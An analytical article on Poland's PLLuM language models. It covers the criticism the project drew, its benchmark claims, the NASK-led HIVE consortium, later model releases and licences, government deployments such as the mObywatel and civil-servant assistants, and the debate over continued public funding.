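The harshest criticism came from anonymous Hugging Face users. In the discussion *National/European LLMs and it's CRUCIAL value for national economies survival; PLLuM roadmap?*, PickMyNick congratulated Poland on building its own models and asked how businesses and programmers could join in. Another user replied that PLLuM looked like "a grant scam", saying that it had cost about PLN 15 million and had no research paper or benchmark results, while volunteers had made a better model, Bielik, in their free time. A third user called Bielik amateurish and claimed, without giving figures, that PLLuM beat it in every way.

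The complaint about documentation was largely justified at the time. The model card listed the source models, the licences and the approximate amount of training text, but it gave no scores to support its claim of superiority over other models. Kocoń and colleagues supplied the missing detail in a long paper in November 2025, more than eight months after the release.

The accusation of a scam was not justified. The grant paid for a year's work by six institutions, including tens of thousands of handwritten instructions and human judgements. At about €3.5 million, it was small for a project of this kind. It is harder to say whether the state would have got better value by supporting Bielik. Bielik's volunteers did not bear all of its costs, since, as one user pointed out, they had trained it on computers at Cyfronet.

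Bielik's developers were more polite in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, published in May 2025. They credit PLLuM and other Polish projects with "important strides", but add that many of these models have restrictive licences, perform less well, or need far more computing power for similar results. The criticism of licences applies to PLLuM's non-commercial models and, to a lesser extent, its Llama models, but not to its Apache-licensed 12B model, which is close to Bielik in size.

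In its slides, the ministry presented the two projects as partners that collect data together, exchange skills and build models that complement each other.

### The ranking shown at the launch

The ministry's main evidence of quality was the Polish Linguistic and Cultural Competency Benchmark. Its 600 questions cover history, geography, culture and tradition, art and entertainment, grammar, and vocabulary. On the slides, the non-commercial 8x7B chat model scored 68, GPT-4 Turbo 67 and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B 44.

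This was a good result for a model with 13 billion active parameters, but it does not show that PLLuM had overtaken OpenAI. A one-point lead on 600 questions amounts to about six answers, and the standard error of a score near 68 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{600}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 points. OpenAI had also introduced a successor to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, in May 2024. The DeepSeek entry was a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, and not R1 itself. Bielik was missing from the slide.

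The ranking was also not independent, because researchers at OPI, a member of the consortium, had written the benchmark. It tests the kind of knowledge that extra Polish text should improve, and measures little of the kind of reasoning that PLLuM got wrong in the sock puzzle. Companies could not use the top-scoring model commercially.

### Kocoń's view of the datasets

Kocoń told Science in Poland that the project's models were "a less valuable resource" than the collected texts, instructions and dialogues, which developers could use to adapt any other open model to Polish.

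This view is persuasive because open models go out of date quickly, while a good collection of Polish text and human judgements lasts longer. Mixtral 8x7B was already more than a year old when PLLuM came out, and the consortium has since adapted a newer model, Google's Gemma 3. However, most of the datasets were not released to the public.

Kocoń said the public chat had given the developers access to several hundred thousand conversations, which would show them how Poles use such a system and help them improve later models.

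## NASK as leader since 2025: new models and use in public offices

NASK took over leadership of the consortium from Wrocław University of Science and Technology when the first models came out in February 2025. The consortium took the name HIVE, kept all six founders and gained two members, the Center for Information Technology (COI) and Cyfronet. COI would build PLLuM into mObywatel and into software for civil servants, and Cyfronet would supply computing power.

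NASK gave no reason for the change of leader in its announcement, but the work was shifting toward implementation. In Research in Poland (2025), Agnieszka Karlińska, the NASK researcher chosen to lead HIVE, described it as a follow-up to PLLuM "focused on implementation". NASK was a natural choice for that phase because it already ran large services for the state, including the education network.

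The ministry's grant for HIVE was PLN 18,983,055, according to NASK's *Supporting Public Administration*, 31% more than the grant for the first models. Cyfronet says the project ran from 20 February to 31 December 2025 and aimed to automate repetitive office work through pilot projects. The consortium has continued working through 2026, but it is unclear how much the state has paid for the work since the grant ended.

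NASK took on much more work when it became leader in 2025. Its AI Safety Research Center now coordinates development and deployment, and its experts build and test the assistant for civil servants. Some responsibilities lie outside NASK. The University of Lodz's *UniLodz Scientists in the HIVE AI Project* names Piotr Pęzik, who worked on the instruction data in 2024, as HIVE's operational manager. The ministry is still the models' official provider under the EU's AI Act.

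### The models since July 2025

NASK released HIVE's first models on 16 July 2025. Polskie Radio's *Poland's NASK launches larger, safer PLLuM AI model* (2025) reports that NASK described the training corpus as "much better prepared and larger", with texts from government websites, the Public Information Bulletin (where public bodies post official documents) and an online science library. The model card for PLLuM's July version lists a corpus of about 150 billion tokens, the same as for the first family, so any improvement probably came from better preparation of the data.

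Only universities, research institutes, museums and similar bodies may download the July models, so an ordinary town hall cannot use them. NASK checks each applicant and can refuse access.

More models followed in August, listed in *PLLuM 12B base 2508*, and a new generation in December. According to the Institute of Slavic Studies PAS's *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models*, that generation has 11 models, all under open licences.

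| Version | Size and type | Source model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2507 (July 2025) | 12B base, instruct and chat | Mistral Nemo | PLLuM's own, for research and heritage bodies |
| 2508 (August 2025) | 12B base; 70B instruct and chat | Llama for the 70B models | not stated |
| 2512 (December 2025) | 4B | Gemma 3 4B (Google) | Apache 2.0 for the chat model |
| 2512 | 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | open |
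| 2512 | 12B | Mistral Nemo | Apache 2.0 for the chat model |
| 2512 | 70B | not stated | open |

The December models reached the public over several months. A hosting company's listings date *PLLuM-4B-chat-2512* (2026) to 15 January and *PLLuM-12B-chat-2512* (2026) to 2 February. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji says it placed the 4B, 8B and 12B base models on the EU market on 21 May 2026. In April 2026, University of Lodz's *The Next Step in the Development of the Polish Language Model PLLuM* (2026) announced an agreement with IBM to build another variant on the company's open Granite 4.0 model.

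The licences are probably the biggest improvement for companies and offices. Unlike the first family, the December generation has no restricted version that is better than the open one.

The rules for collecting text had also changed. In 2024 the consortium's lawyers allowed protected works in open models only with permission or an open licence. For the December base models, the developers also used part of Common Crawl from September 2025, after checking websites for notices that reserved the right to mine their text. They looked for these notices in terms of service and in the files that give instructions to web crawlers, and human annotators decided how to interpret unclear wording. The Institute of Slavic Studies mentions only licence agreements, public domain sources and Creative Commons material, and so omits the large category of text from Common Crawl. To remove illegal content, the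 developers used material published by NASK's computer security team, among other sources.

Kocoń and colleagues estimate that the December corpus contained about 6.7 billion space-separated units, presumably words. At roughly three tokens per Polish word, that is about 20 billion tokens, compared with about 30 billion for the first Apache-licensed models.

The instruction data grew much more, from 77,574 examples to about 163,000. About 45,000 of these (28%, up from 7% in 2024) came from other language models, Mixtral 8x22B and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. People wrote or corrected about 70,000 (43%). *Radosław Nielek* (2026), Rzeczpospolita's interview with NASK's director, therefore slightly overstates the share of handmade data when it describes PLLuM as relying mainly on it.

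### The model that reads images

NASK's researchers have built experimental models that combine PLLuM with image recognition. In February 2026, Statkiewicz, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added a 12B version and one built on the rival model Bielik (*LLaVA-PLLuM*).

The official version is taking longer. Tokarz (2026) reports in *KPRM i Senat wkraczają w świat algorytmów* a training collection of 30 million images and a test called PoVisLE, with 1,117 photographs and 2,366 questions. The model should eventually read scanned letters and forms, so that a citizen could photograph an official letter and get an explanation in plain Polish. Nielek said in Forsal.pl's *PLLuM zyska wzrok jeszcze w tym roku* (11 September 2026) that the work was nearly finished and he expected a release before the end of the year, but there was no sign of one by early December.

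### Answering from official documents

A language model's memory is a poor source for official advice because the law changes after training ends. Deputy digital minister Dariusz Standerski gave an example in Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników* (2026), in which an official asks whether the office may enter a same-sex couple's foreign marriage certificate in the Polish register. Standerski said the assistant cites a regulation that came into force the day before, along with rulings by Poland's Supreme Administrative Court and the EU's Court of Justice.

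A model trained in 2025 cannot have learned a regulation from August 2026, so its text must be supplied with the question. A search program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and the software gives the model the numbered passages along with the question. PLLuM's standard prompt for this instructs the model to use only the documents supplied, cite them by number, and return a fixed sentence if they do not contain the answer. The consortium trained its newer instruct and chat models to answer questions this way.

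This lets an office update the assistant by adding a document, without retraining the model, and lets an official check each citation. The assistant can still make mistakes if the search misses an important ruling or the model misreads the results.

### mObywatel and local government

The assistant in mObywatel is the most widely used service built on PLLuM. By 24 August 2026 it had handled more than 1.17 million messages in 730,000 conversations, according to Tokarz. People asked most often about identity cards, passports and vehicle registration.

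That is about 1.6 messages per conversation, so most people sent only one or two. Some probably got their answer at once, and others probably gave up. The figures measure how much people use the assistant, but not how often it is right.

Several local authorities use PLLuM too. Gdynia uses it to search its Public Information Bulletin, Łódź uses it to analyse internal documents, and Poznań is trying it in the city's contact office. The Ministry of Development and Technology and the regional government of Lubusz also use it. Nobody knows the full number of users, because anyone may install an open model without telling NASK.

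The boldest claim about time saved concerns Międzyzdroje, a small seaside town. In Rzeczpospolita's *Nowe rozwiązanie w polskich urzędach* (2026), digital minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said that ExtrAct, a system that pulls information out of deeds and land registers, would cut the time an official's work takes to a fifth on average. ExtrAct probably runs on PLLuM, since the newspaper elsewhere lists Międzyzdroje as using PLLuM for this kind of work. But the town developed the trial with the ministry and another research institute, IDEAS, so NASK deserves little credit for the result. A minister's estimate is also much weaker evidence than timing officials with and without the system.

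### The assistant for civil servants

NASK's own main product for government is at an earlier stage. In Rzeczpospolita's *Asystent AI pomoże urzędnikom w prawie. Pierwsze moduły są już gotowe* (2026), published on 29 September, NASK said that a pilot had been running at the Ministry of Digital Affairs since July. Four functions were ready for use:

- searching and analysing the law
- comparing versions of a document
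- summarising documents
- removing personal data from documents

An editing assistant was due in September. A tool for drafting letters was due by the end of the year, and NASK planned to connect it to the two document management systems that Polish offices use. Officials would use it mainly for repetitive cases. Whoever signs a letter is responsible for its contents, and the ministry intends to write guidelines on checking drafts.

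It is less clear whether trials have begun at the Prime Minister's Chancellery and the Senate. Tokarz reported on 24 August that they had just begun at both, and at the office of the General Counsel, which represents the state in court. On the same day, PLLuM's X account said only that the model "will go to" more offices, including the Chancellery and the Senate. Five weeks later, NASK named only the Ministry of Digital Affairs as a pilot site and said the General Counsel's office would get the assistant in the coming weeks. The Chancellery and Senate trials are therefore best treated as plans as of the end of September. NASK also expected local authorities to join the pilot before the end of the year.

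In the early tests, when the assistant removed personal data from a document, it blacked out every date, including the date of issue, which should stay visible. NASK said its September version was much better, but gave no error rate.

The legal function is the hardest to get right. Standerski said that testers enter a legal problem, receive two or three answers and pick the one closest to current law. This helps improve the assistant but cannot show whether it is good enough, because the best answer may still be wrong.

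*Rzeczpospolita* asked NASK what share of the legal answers were correct, what errors were most common, and what standard the assistant had to meet before officials could use it. NASK replied by describing its method. It assesses the search separately from the written answer, and checks that the answer agrees with the law, cites correctly and is supported by the sources.

Two of the search measures are recall and precision. If a question requires four legal sources and the assistant returns five documents, including three of the four, recall is 3/4 (75%) and precision is 3/5 (60%). Low recall is the greater danger for an official, who can discard an irrelevant ruling but may never learn of a missing one. On other measures, the assistant scores higher if it puts the most useful sources near the top of the list.

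This is a sensible way to test such a system. But NASK had already declared the legal search ready for use, and giving the scores would have been more convincing.

### PUMA and Bielik 3.1

In August 2026, *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of Polish culture with 900 handmade tasks involving images, recordings and documents. A model might have to recognise a painting by Jacek Malczewski, identify soups from photographs or transcribe a stained handwritten recipe. It scores a point only if its answer meets all of the task's conditions.

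Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 79.7% of the tasks right. Polish models could take only some parts of the test and did poorly on those, according to *Benchmark PUMA*, a commentary published in October (Wilkowski, 2026). Wilkowski concludes that adapting a model to Polish culture is not enough, and suggests that developers might do better to build specialised models for government, science and museums.

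The test comes from OPI, a member of HIVE, so the result is hard to dismiss as hostile. However, it is unclear which versions of PLLuM, if any, took part in PUMA. Nielek said in September that PLLuM still worked only with text, so any entry was probably an experimental model like those from NASK's researchers. PUMA is therefore weak evidence about the text models that offices use, though it suggests that the coming image model will need to do much better. Modest-sized models generally do poorly on these tasks. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored between 7% and 17% in the three image categories, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 82% and 85%.

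Cyfronet is helping to build both of the main Polish models, PLLuM and Bielik. Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland’s Bielik announces new 11B AI model* (2026) reported on 24 November that SpeakLeash and Cyfronet had released Bielik 11B v3.1, an experimental model that supports 56 languages and can switch step-by-step reasoning on and off. It can also use outside tools, and its scores on tests of tool use rose by up to 45 percentage points, according to eGospodarka.pl's *Bielik 3.1*. This gain does not show how Bielik compares with PLLuM. Bielik's developers are working on a model with more than 100 billion parameters, which would be larger than any PLLuM model.

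### Whether the state should keep paying

In *Po co Polsce własny model AI?* (Rotkiewicz, 2026), the interviewer asked Cyfronet's director, Marek Magryś, why Poland should build two small models when American and Chinese ones already speak Polish very well and give better answers. Magryś compared the Polish models to forklifts and the American ones to container ships. He said that neither Poland nor Europe has the money for models that large, but that smaller ones can do particular jobs, and a company can run them on its own machines without sending data to a cloud it doesn't control.

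Public offices have good reason to use a locally hosted model instead of ChatGPT for confidential files. The need for local hosting is a weaker reason to fund PLLuM, because offices can also run open models from Mistral or Google on their own servers.

Nielek argues for PLLuM on the grounds of control, security and the skills that Polish researchers gain from the work. The control is partial, since the state can decide how PLLuM handles disputed history or harmful requests, but not what went into the foreign models it is built on. The skills argument seems stronger, since the ministry needs people who can judge an AI system even if it ends up buying one. Infor.pl's *Palantir Maven w polskiej armii* reports that the army has just bought an American command system from Palantir, which shows that the state is willing to buy abroad.

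Specialised models are the main alternative to a general Polish one. Nauka w Polsce's *Powstała nowa rodzina polskich modeli językowych do wyszukiwania informacji* (July 2026) reported that OPI had built PolDense, a family of models that only search for information, one of which led a public ranking for Polish. A better search model might improve a legal assistant more than a better chat model would, because the assistant cannot cite a ruling that the search missed.

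Nielek told *Rzeczpospolita* that for ordinary exchanges, careful tuning and deployment are becoming more important relative to a model's sophistication, and the developers do not intend to make PLLuM bigger in the near future. Public money is easiest to justify for work that foreign companies have little reason to do, such as collecting official Polish texts, writing tests based on Polish law and connecting assistants to the offices' own systems. It is harder to justify for a general chatbot. NASK could test how much PLLuM's Polish training adds by having PLLuM and an unmodified open model answer the same questions from officials, using the same documents.
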